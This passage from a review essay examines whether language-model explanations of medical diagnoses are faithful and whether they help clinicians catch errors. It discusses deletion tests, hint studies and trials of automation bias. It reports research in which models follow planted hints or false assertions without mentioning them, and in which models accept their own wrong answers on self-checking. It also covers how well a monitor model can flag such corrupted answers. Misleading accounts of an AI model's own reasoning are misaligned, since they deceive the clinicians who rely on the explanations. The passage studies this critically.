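That interpretation depends on an unstated assumption that a reason matters only if removing it would change the answer. Suppose the findings on the opaque chest include three signs that the white side has lost volume: the mediastinum has moved towards it, the ribs on that side are unusually close together, and the other lung has expanded into the space. A careful radiologist diagnoses a collapse if at least two of these signs are present, because any one might have another cause. With only one sign, the radiologist diagnoses an effusion,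 the most common explanation.

| What the researchers remove | Signs left | Radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Collapse |
| The shift | 2 | Collapse |
| The crowded ribs | 2 | Collapse |
| The expanded lung | 2 | Collapse |
| Any two signs | 1 | Effusion |

No single removal changes the answer, so the score is 0 ÷ 3 = 0. By this measure all three signs are rationalisations, although the radiologist used every one of them. A model that ignored the signs and copied "collapse" from the referral form would also score 0. Removing the signs in pairs distinguishes the two, because the radiologist's answer changes for all three pairs and the model's for none. Someone who required all three signs would get a perfect score of 1, even though they would miss the diagnosis if a single phrase were missing.

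Something like this happened in Afolabi and colleagues' sample question, which describes a baby boy with recurrent infections, pale skin, silver hair and a distinctive abnormality in his white blood cells. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but this removed almost no information because the next sentence still mentions his several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". Likewise, the newborn's heart defect still suggests DiGeorge syndrome after the researchers delete the facial features.

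Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) state the problem formally in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*. If several steps can substitute for one another, each may score low on its own even though the group supports the answer. To address this, they look for the "minimal core", the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer. Any two of the three signs form a minimal core for the radiologist, while the core for the model that copies the referral form contains no signs.

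Finding the core exactly would require testing all 2ᵀ subsets of T steps. Chowdhury and Manocha instead delete steps one after another for as long as the answer stays the same. On six sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, they could delete 46% of the steps on average and keep the original answer in 86% of cases. About half the steps remained, far more than the tenth that Afolabi and colleagues found by removing evidence one piece at a time. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and models differ.

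In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted sentences from the model's written reasoning and reached a harsher conclusion. Across 486 medical questions, fewer than 2% of these deletions changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer. They call such reasoning "decorative". In their example, a 61-year-old man has kidney injury, a net-like rash on his feet and a raised count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The model diagnosed cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of fatty plaque break off and block small arteries. It would almost always give the same diagnosis if the sentence about eosinophils were deleted.

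A doctor probably would too, because the rash and kidney injury so soon after the procedure already point to the diagnosis. The deletion also leaves the eosinophil count in the question, so the model can still read it there.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection. They argue that if a model had k separate routes to its answer, removing one step could disrupt at most 1/k of them, so the share of steps that matter could be as high as 1/k. On a task that asks whether film reviews are positive, only 0.1% of deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer. By their formula, this would require 1,000 routes, which they reasonably consider absurd. But disrupting one route doesn't change the answer if another still leads to it. With two separate routes, removing any one step leaves at least one route intact, so the score is zero rather than one half.

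One of their own experiments fits the redundancy explanation. They wrote film reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, and used them to test three models whose reasoning they had classed as decorative. Deleting a step changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for reviews with a single cue. Each piece of evidence matters more when the evidence is finely balanced, and the same models then look much more faithful.

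Single-removal tests also agree with other judgements of faithfulness more for some models than for others. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared the test's results with reference labels for four models on a set of algebra questions. Agreement ranged from 40.8 for GPT-4o to −2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

### An unstable model can score well

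Chance, by contrast, raises the score. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers remove. If it answered A to the full question, each removal has a 30% chance of appearing to change the answer. With five cited concepts, the expected score is 0.30, and there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one concept will look causal even though none had any effect.

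The newborn example may include changes of this kind. The paper's summary of the case doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's diagnosis, or underactive parathyroid glands, which was its answer, so there was apparently nothing to delete from the description of the baby. Yet the answer reportedly changed both times. The paper also shows that GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the researchers reworded this question without changing any clinical details.

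*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* has enough data for a rough check. The researchers asked each question ten times, at a setting that allows the model's answers to vary, and also tried three harmless paraphrases. The first two columns below follow from the consistency rates they report:

| Model | Repeats that differed from the usual answer | Paraphrases that changed the answer | Removals that changed the answer |
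|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, a paraphrase meant to be harmless changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had called important, so their scores are almost no evidence that the cited concepts mattered. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removals changed the answer more than twice as often as paraphrases did, so some of the concepts probably mattered. The comparison is inexact because a paraphrase rewrites the whole question while a removal changes only part of it, and because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the paraphrases, may have lost details. The paper also doesn't report the setting that affects how much answers in the removal test would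 vary by chance.

Instability could also explain much of the gap between correct and incorrect answers. A model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, and almost any change can then alter its answer. Redundancy would add to the gap, because exam writers usually give several clues to the correct answer. When one is removed, the others still support that answer, whereas a wrong answer had less support to begin with.

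The paper reports that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score (rank correlation −0.466), and takes this as a sign that consistent answers can come from stable shortcuts. Some probably do, but a model that answered consistently because it had weighed several good clues would produce the same correlation.

### What survives

Unacknowledged hints are stronger evidence than single removals. Redundancy can hide an influence, but neither redundancy nor chance would make a model favour the particular option that the researchers chose. ChatGPT answered 9% of Afolabi and colleagues' questions incorrectly without a hint, but when given a wrong hint, it chose the hinted option 74% of the time. The hint clearly caused most of those wrong answers, and the explanations don't mention it.

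The main objection comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which argues that an explanation compresses a very complicated computation, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava had three small models answer the same hinted questions many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly raised this chance.

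Zaman and Srivastava fairly warn against treating every omission as a fabrication, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But this is less reassuring for a radiologist, who reads one draft rather than 16. If the referral form determined the diagnosis and the explanation mentions only the X-ray, the explanation would be unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' standard. Even if we call it incomplete instead, it misleads the radiologist about the model's reliability.

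*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), a larger medical study, gives some detail on which hints go unmentioned. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 8,627 questions. They added either a false clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. The bare assertion was more persuasive. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% of the time after the false claim.

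GPT-5.4 chose the stated option 71 percentage points more often when an authority asserted it, but four points more often when a patient did. A referring doctor's mistaken guess is probably closer to the authority's assertion.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, the two open-weight models mentioned the added text in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces (their full chains of thought). GPT-5.4 doesn't show its full trace. In their visible answers, the three models mentioned the false claim 46% to 90% of the time, but they mentioned the bare assertion, which was more persuasive, only 7% to 27% of the time.

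When a visible answer didn't mention the bare assertion, the model had still followed it 61% to 88% of the time. When the answer didn't mention the false claim, the model had usually ignored it, following it only 2% to 15% of the time.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also looked at 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still reached the planted answer, the written reasoning must have carried the cue's influence. When the cue was a false claim, the model typically began to give the planted answer at least half the time about a third of the way through the trace. When it was a bare assertion, this point came nearly three quarters of the way through. However, the researchers had no ordinary traces for comparison,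 and models may generally commit to an answer late.

These traces helped produce the answer, since they led the model to it even after the cue was removed. But they didn't show that the answer had originally come from the cue. A radiologist could read steps that really did produce "effusion" without learning that the referral form had biased them from the start.

Corrupted answers are easier to detect from the full trace than from the visible answer. The researchers gave another model, GPT-4.1-mini, one or the other and asked it to flag answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. With false alarms held to 5%, it caught up to 78% of the corrupted answers from traces and at most 32% from visible answers. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote GPT-4.1-mini's instructions after studying the same data. Companies that sell the strongest models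 generally withhold the full trace, leaving hospitals with only the visible answer to check.

### Testing a free-text impression

All the medical tests described here used multiple-choice questions. In their October 2026 review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues call faithfulness the most weakly covered of the six aspects they considered. They found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed, but *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* and Basu and Chakraborty's study also did this with medical questions. Those questions were multiple-choice too, so the review is still right that nobody has a faithfulness test for free text about a patient whose record changes over time. The scoring rubric that Jiang and colleagues propose isn't such a test, because it covers only the reasoning visible in a response. They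 say that testing what produced the response would need a separate experiment that alters the evidence or the reasoning.

The first difficulty with impressions is deciding whether the answer has changed. A change is easy to see in a multiple-choice answer, but two impressions can mean the same thing in very different words, and one added word can change the meaning, as when "collapse" becomes "possible collapse". Researchers would have to compare the drafts on specific points, such as the diagnosis, the side of the body, the degree of certainty and the recommended next test. They would also have to show that different raters agree on these points more than chance would predict.

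Deleting evidence is also riskier in a radiology report than in an exam question. If the findings don't mention a shift, a reader tends to assume that the mediastinum is in the middle, so the deletion changes the evidence instead of just hiding it. Reversing the shift is a cleaner test, because radiologists know how the impression should change. Real records also repeat facts, so the researchers would have to alter every mention, including those in old reports.

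Because clues can be redundant and drafts can vary by chance, researchers would need to alter clues in pairs as well as singly, and produce many drafts from the unaltered findings to see how much the impression varies anyway. With five clues, there are 16 versions of a case: the original, five with one clue altered and ten with two. Twenty drafts of each version make 320 drafts per case, or 16,000 for 50 cases. That is too many for a panel of radiologists to read, so a program would have to do most of the comparing, with radiologists checking a sample of its work.

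A hint test would take less work. The researchers could put a wrong diagnosis on the referral form, such as "known effusion" for a patient with a collapsed lung, and produce drafts with and without it. They would then count how often the impression changed to match the form, and how often the explanation for the changed impression mentioned the form.

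## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong impression?

Even an explanation that doesn't show how the model reached its answer could make impressions safer if it helps a reader notice that the diagnosis is wrong. The model would be no more accurate, but fewer of its errors would reach the patient. Suppose the effusion draft included "the mediastinum has moved to the left, as expected". A radiologist who glanced at the X-ray would see that this is false and would probably reconsider the diagnosis.

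But a convincing reason could also make an error harder to reject. The draft might instead add, correctly, that a large effusion is the most common cause of a completely white side, and a hurried reader might then accept the diagnosis more readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes doctors defer more, but found no study that tested this directly.

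We can't tell from average accuracy which effect is stronger, so we need to look at how readers treat wrong advice. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 drafts, and adding explanations makes readers accept an extra 5% of the right drafts and an extra 5% of the wrong ones. They accept four more correct impressions and one more wrong one, so their accuracy goes up even though they catch one fewer error.

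### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Doctors often follow wrong advice, even in fields they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

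*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

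The group with planted errors averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and the other group averaged 84.9%. This gap understates the effect of the errors, because half of the first group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 points. Not every participant saw the errors, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

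In at least one case, the wrong advice came with reasons. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the case, which comes from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted advice gave the diagnosis as ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, an electrical test of the muscles. The physicians had not received an electromyogram, so anyone who looked for it would have found a reason to distrust the advice.

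The trial can't show whether such reasons made the errors easier or harder to catch, because no group saw the same wrong diagnoses without the reasons. Physicians also earned points for naming findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, according to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). A physician who repeated a false reason could therefore lose points without choosing the wrong disease. But the group with planted errors also did worse on the top diagnosis alone, scoring 76.1% against 90.5%.

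A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), suggests that doctors can benefit from a warning that contains no medical reasoning. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

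### Highlights on an image

In 2022 and early 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. The explanations were not written text but highlights on the chest X-ray, marking the areas that the model had used.

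pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary on a patient safety website, gives the main results. With a standard model and highlights, accuracy rose 4.4 points above the clinicians' unaided baseline. With a systematically biased model, it fell 11.3 points, and adding the highlights recovered little of the loss.

This isn't very surprising, since a model that diagnosed an effusion in the opaque chest and one that diagnosed a collapse could both highlight the entire right side. Jabbour drew a similar lesson in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and called for better tools for showing clinicians why a model makes a particular decision.

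A more recent study of brain scans seems more encouraging. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yeşil, 2026) summarises a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They read scans without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The predictions were right 80% of the time. When a prediction was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI.

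That comparison combines the benefit of the annotations with the benefit of being told the right answer, and it leaves out the 20% of cases in which the advice was wrong. It therefore only weakly supports Yeşil's conclusion that annotations help clinicians make better decisions. The trial's more useful finding is that ignoring right advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did. Right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, so there were many more chances to ignore right advice than to follow wrong advice. An explanation that only made doctors more suspicious could do harm by leading them to ignore right advice.

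### Explanations in words

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the radiologist's situation. In it, 101 US radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from CT or MRI images and a short description. One group worked without AI, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw its list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and one saw its diagnosis with a chain of thought.

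| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Readers' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential (first item) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the paper separates outputs with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones.

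Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column doesn't support this. Based on the percentages and group sizes, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 34 of 120 assessments (28%) when they saw little explanation and in 28 of 92 (30%) when they saw a chain of thought. The chain of thought did much better than the differential list, but compared with a bare diagnosis, it mainly seems to have made radiologists more willing to follow correct advice.

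GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it gave a chain of thought than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups of readers. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this excludes the cases where the support made the most difference.

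When the diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time with a correct chain of thought and 94.0% of the time with an incorrect one. If they had been checking the reasoning, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the steps.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more general experiment on AI advice, found much the same. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation, up from 69.9% without one. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and according to the paper, the gain should not be taken as evidence that explanations help people tell the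 two apart.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Some medical systems attach passages from textbooks and guidelines to their answers so that doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that used the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

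Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

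Paying attention to the citations was sensible. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But in the few cases where a wrong answer came with a passage that seemed to support it, the physicians lost most of their resistance to that answer.

This is the best evidence that a convincing reason makes an error harder to reject, but it isn't proof. It comes from 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which answers had supportive citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise and observational. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or only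 share its topic.

For the case of the opaque chest, it would be easy to find a passage that is only on the same topic. The draft impression of effusion could cite a genuine radiology article on how common large effusions are. A reader who checked the citation would find the cited claim in the article, but would learn nothing about this patient's mediastinum.

### What people like to read

Asking people which explanations they like is much easier than finding out which ones help them catch errors. In November 2026, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence Preferences During Diagnosis* reported a study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients). Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

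This is a reason to write explanations differently for patients and doctors, but satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although readers given one of them followed most of the wrong diagnoses. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, physicians gave their highest ratings to a model whose explanations never mentioned the hints that had changed its exam answers. Preferences also depend on the reader's job. In Phadke and colleagues' study, oncologists had no clear favourite among three kinds of impression, while radiologists largely rejected the long ones.

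The preference for causal explanations could even be a problem. "A collapsed lung leaves room for the mediastinum to move into" is a satisfying explanation and true of collapsed lungs in general, but it helps a reader catch an error only if it leads them to check whether this patient's mediastinum has moved.

### Reasons a busy reader can check

A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist with the X-ray open can check a statement about the windpipe in a second or two. If the only reason given is "appearances are most consistent with an effusion", the radiologist can only agree or start the case again. This favours explanations that point the reader to something specific to check.

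The simplest explanation links the impression to a named finding, such as "Collapse of the right lung, because the mediastinum has moved to the right." If the finding isn't there, the reader knows something is wrong. Checking for the finding would have exposed the electromyogram that nobody had supplied. It helps much less when a model cites only the findings that support its impression, since "Effusion, because the right side is completely white" would pass.

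A draft could also state a prediction that might fail: "If this is a large effusion alone, the mediastinum should have moved to the left." A reader could then check the mediastinum and reject the effusion draft if it hasn't moved that way. The predicted finding shouldn't also be expected under the main alternative. "The right side should look white" wouldn't help, because a collapsed lung would look white too. The if-then statement must also be true. Without the word "alone", the example above would have led a reader to reject the real effusion in Radiopaedia's case, where the lung underneath had collapsed.

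The third form is a reason against the main alternative diagnosis, like the last sentence of the collapse draft: "A large effusion would have pushed the mediastinum to the left." The clinician can see from this which other diagnosis was considered and what evidence would make it plausible again. But the alternative may be a weak one. An effusion draft with careful reasons against pneumonia would look thorough even if it never mentioned collapse.

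Naming alternatives is probably not enough to help clinicians catch a wrong impression. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, readers given a differential list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice most often. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages readers from thinking of other diagnoses. However, the wrong diagnoses in that group came from a partly different set of cases, so the format may not fully explain the result.

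Of the three forms, the prediction seems most likely to protect against a familiar diagnosis that the details count against. In Jullien and colleagues' tests, models usually recognised a correct medical principle even when they failed to apply it to the patient. A model that overlooks the shift may therefore still state correctly which way an effusion pushes, and the radiologist can then apply that rule. No published trial appears to have compared the three forms, so this remains a hypothesis, and a tired radiologist might skip the check whichever form it took.

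Readers could record their own judgement before they see the draft, as radiologists do when they dictate the findings first, including the direction of the shift, but this may not solve that problem. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became progressively less reliable. Writing down their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

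### The cost in time

Clinicians spend extra time reading a longer impression for every patient, but the added text helps only with the few impressions that are wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, outputs with a chain of thought averaged 189 words and those with little explanation averaged 63. At 240 words a minute, the extra text takes about half a minute to read. The 11-word sentence about the effusion in the collapse draft takes about three seconds.

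Suppose that one impression in 200 contains a dangerous error, and that an explanation helps readers catch one in ten of the errors they would otherwise have missed. Readers would then catch at most one extra error per 2,000 impressions, and that assumes they would have missed every error without the explanation. Reading the chain of thought for all 2,000 would take about 17 hours, and reading the single sentence would take about an hour and a half. A longer explanation might help readers catch more errors, but they would have to catch over ten times as many to match the single sentence per hour of reading.

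These figures leave out the time readers spend looking back at the image. In the brain-scan trial, correct advice with annotations saved an average of 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yeşil suggests that checking the annotations used up the time the advice might have saved.

A hospital could reduce the burden of explanations by asking the model for a reason only when the main alternative diagnosis would change the next step in care, for example from draining an effusion to looking for a tumour. The radiologist could also see the reason while editing the draft and decide whether to keep it in the signed report. Many clinicians copy the conclusion into their own records, so reasoning that helped the radiologist only briefly could otherwise stay there for years.

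## Can a causal model or a separate check do what a written explanation cannot?

Because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong impression, some developers give part of the work to a separate component. This component might derive the diagnosis, work out what findings to expect from each diagnosis, recheck the draft, or assess whether there is enough evidence for any diagnosis.

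### A graph that reaches the conclusion

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a link from dengue to a low platelet count. In the strictest design, a program derives the conclusion from the graph, and a language model may only put it into words. The explanation is then almost guaranteed to be faithful, because it records the steps the program took.

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes one such system, the CKG Clinical Explanation Engine. It explains the output of an earlier program from *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026). The earlier program has hand-encoded knowledge of dengue, malaria and influenza. Each finding has separate ratings for how characteristic it is of a disease, how important it is, and how strongly it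 counts for or against the diagnosis. The program compares the patient with these disease profiles and adds up the evidence.

The engine then applies fixed rules. It can recommend a test only if the result is truly missing and a policy that clinicians have reviewed lists that test. One patient had concentrated blood and slightly low platelets, which both fitted dengue closely. The white cell count was on record but did not support dengue, and there was no result for NS1, a protein from the dengue virus. A reader can therefore trace a recommendation for an NS1 test to the missing result and the policy entry.

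Das and colleagues also made the engine treat weak or incomplete evidence as missing in 30 patients, each assessed for all three diseases. Its recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 assessments. In ten of those, it recommended rest and fluids instead of urgent review. The same distinction between weak and missing evidence applies in radiology. "The mediastinum is central" is evidence about an opaque chest, but if the findings don't mention the mediastinum, its position is unknown.

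The full evaluation covered 33,867 assessments of 11,289 patients. Every assessment had its required fields, and every piece of knowledge could be traced to a source file. A separate checking program caught all 450 faults that the researchers planted and accepted all 90 unaltered records. But the planted faults were errors such as a missing premise, an unknown rule or a nonexistent source file, and the program would still accept a false medical rule that had a valid source file. According to Das and colleagues, their results establish that the steps can be audited, but clinical correctness needs a separate evaluation. A fixed procedure worded the reports, so the researchers haven't yet tested whether a language model would keep to the approved content.

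A diagnosis with a complete audit trail can still be wrong. Das reports an accuracy of 99.6% on one dengue dataset and 55.8% on another. The program assigns the final diagnoses by splitting each dataset into two groups, so a patient's diagnosis can depend on who else is in the dataset.

This graph also isn't a causal model in Pearl's sense. It records how strongly a finding supports a disease, but not how the disease produces the finding, so it can't be used to calculate what the findings would have been without the disease. Richens and colleagues built a network that could make this calculation.

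Das encoded three diseases by hand, and a radiology department would need hundreds. In a position paper, Bazgir, Habibdoust Lafmajani and Zhang (2025) propose that language models help to build and update such graphs, which otherwise stay fixed while medicine changes. This would cover more diseases, but the causal graphs that Mathur and colleagues got from language models contained many arrows that didn't belong. In a knowledge graph, a wrong arrow would have an audit trail that made it look official. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which describes a graph for rare diseases, likewise argues that graph structure is not enough without a program that verifies the sources.

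### Working backwards from the diagnosis

A second design keeps the language model's broad knowledge but makes it reason in both directions. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) call their version Dual-Inf in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the patient's findings and lists possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each.
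2. A second copy sees only the diagnoses and recalls the findings that each one usually produces.
3. A third copy compares the two lists with the patient's note, removes faulty explanations and adds missing ones. It marks any diagnosis with fewer than three supporting explanations as low-confidence.
4. The first copy reconsiders the low-confidence diagnoses, and the process repeats up to five times.

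The second step seems well suited to language models, because the models that Jullien and colleagues tested were much better at recognising medical principles than at applying them to a patient.

The researchers tested Dual-Inf on short cases from medical textbooks and exams. Its strongest competitor, self-consistency, had the model write five chains of thought and kept the most consistent answers. These are the results with GPT-4:

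| Measure | Self-consistency | Dual-Inf |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the diagnoses | 0.472 | 0.533 |
| Accuracy of the explanations | 0.334 | 0.446 |
| Factual errors in 100 faulty outputs | 17 | 8.2 |
| Outputs with at least two pieces of evidence missing, out of the same 100 | 89 | 76 |

Dual-Inf also did better with GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. This is one of the few results in which both the diagnoses and the explanations improved. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since Dual-Inf can run three copies of the model for five rounds, while self-consistency runs five chains. More than half of the explanations were still wrong or missing when GPT-4o scored them on the paper's measure.

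The rule about three supporting explanations is crude. The findings on the opaque chest include only two pieces of evidence for a collapse, the white side and the shift, so the rule would label the correct diagnosis low-confidence. The rule also ignores evidence against a diagnosis. A common disease supported by three vague symptoms could pass even if one decisive finding ruled it out, unless the third copy detected the conflict.

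Nothing outside the model checks the recalled findings either. If the model has learned a false rule about a disease, the second copy will probably recall the same rule and confirm the wrong diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that false recall could harm the results and suggest using more advanced models.

### Rechecking the draft against the image

A checker that looks at the X-ray again could catch errors that reasoning from the findings would not reveal. Khan, Maqsood and colleagues (2026) built such a checker into *CogRad*, a system that writes chest X-ray reports with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. One component, the Scout, looks for suspicious regions and estimates the probability of 14 diseases. A second examines those regions more closely, and a third prepares the input for the language model. The checker, called the Verifier, then gives each sentence of the draft a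 confidence score from 0 to 1. If any sentence scores below 0.5, CogRad raises the suspicion scores of all the regions and rewrites the whole report, up to twice.

It is unclear how the Verifier would learn to recognise a false sentence. It is trained on radiologists' real reports, with a target score of 0.9 for every word. The paper describes no training on sentences that don't match the image. A verifier that gave every word 0.9 would meet this target and never trigger a second draft.

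The researchers retrained CogRad without parts of its training signal. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches the radiologist's:

| Version | CheXpert Plus dataset | IU X-Ray dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.322 | 0.724 |
| Without the Verifier's training signal | 0.273 | 0.605 |
| Without the Scout's training signal | 0.289 | 0.576 |
| Without either | Not reported | 0.655 |

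Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the two signals complement each other. If so, removing both should do the most damage, but on the IU X-Ray reports it did less damage than removing either one alone. Differences of this size may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

These ablations also don't test the recheck, because they remove the Verifier's influence on training, and no version keeps that training while switching off the sentence-by-sentence check. About 44% of the findings and devices the full system mentioned were still absent from the radiologist's report, and it missed 41% to 44% of those in the report. Khan and colleagues don't give these figures for the versions without the Verifier, so their study can't show whether the check reduces hallucinations. They do warn against treating the wording scores as a measure of clinical accuracy.

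*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models by having them answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

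Hiding the first answer and asking the question again didn't help much. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or made a compatible one 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of feedback based on the checker's verdicts, at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers in any dataset were correct.

A narrower question worked better. The researchers had the model find the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival answer. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer, and what it observed determined whether the original answer was kept. In the opaque chest example, the competing answers would be effusion and collapse, and the fresh copy would only have to say which way the mediastinum had moved.

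In a first trial, this check overturned 2,809 (23.9%) of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 1,064 (12.1%) of the correct ones. The feature doesn't have to be causal, but knowing what each disease does to the chest is a good way to find one. The study is therefore some of the better evidence for causal reasoning as a check, even though it involved no written causal explanations.

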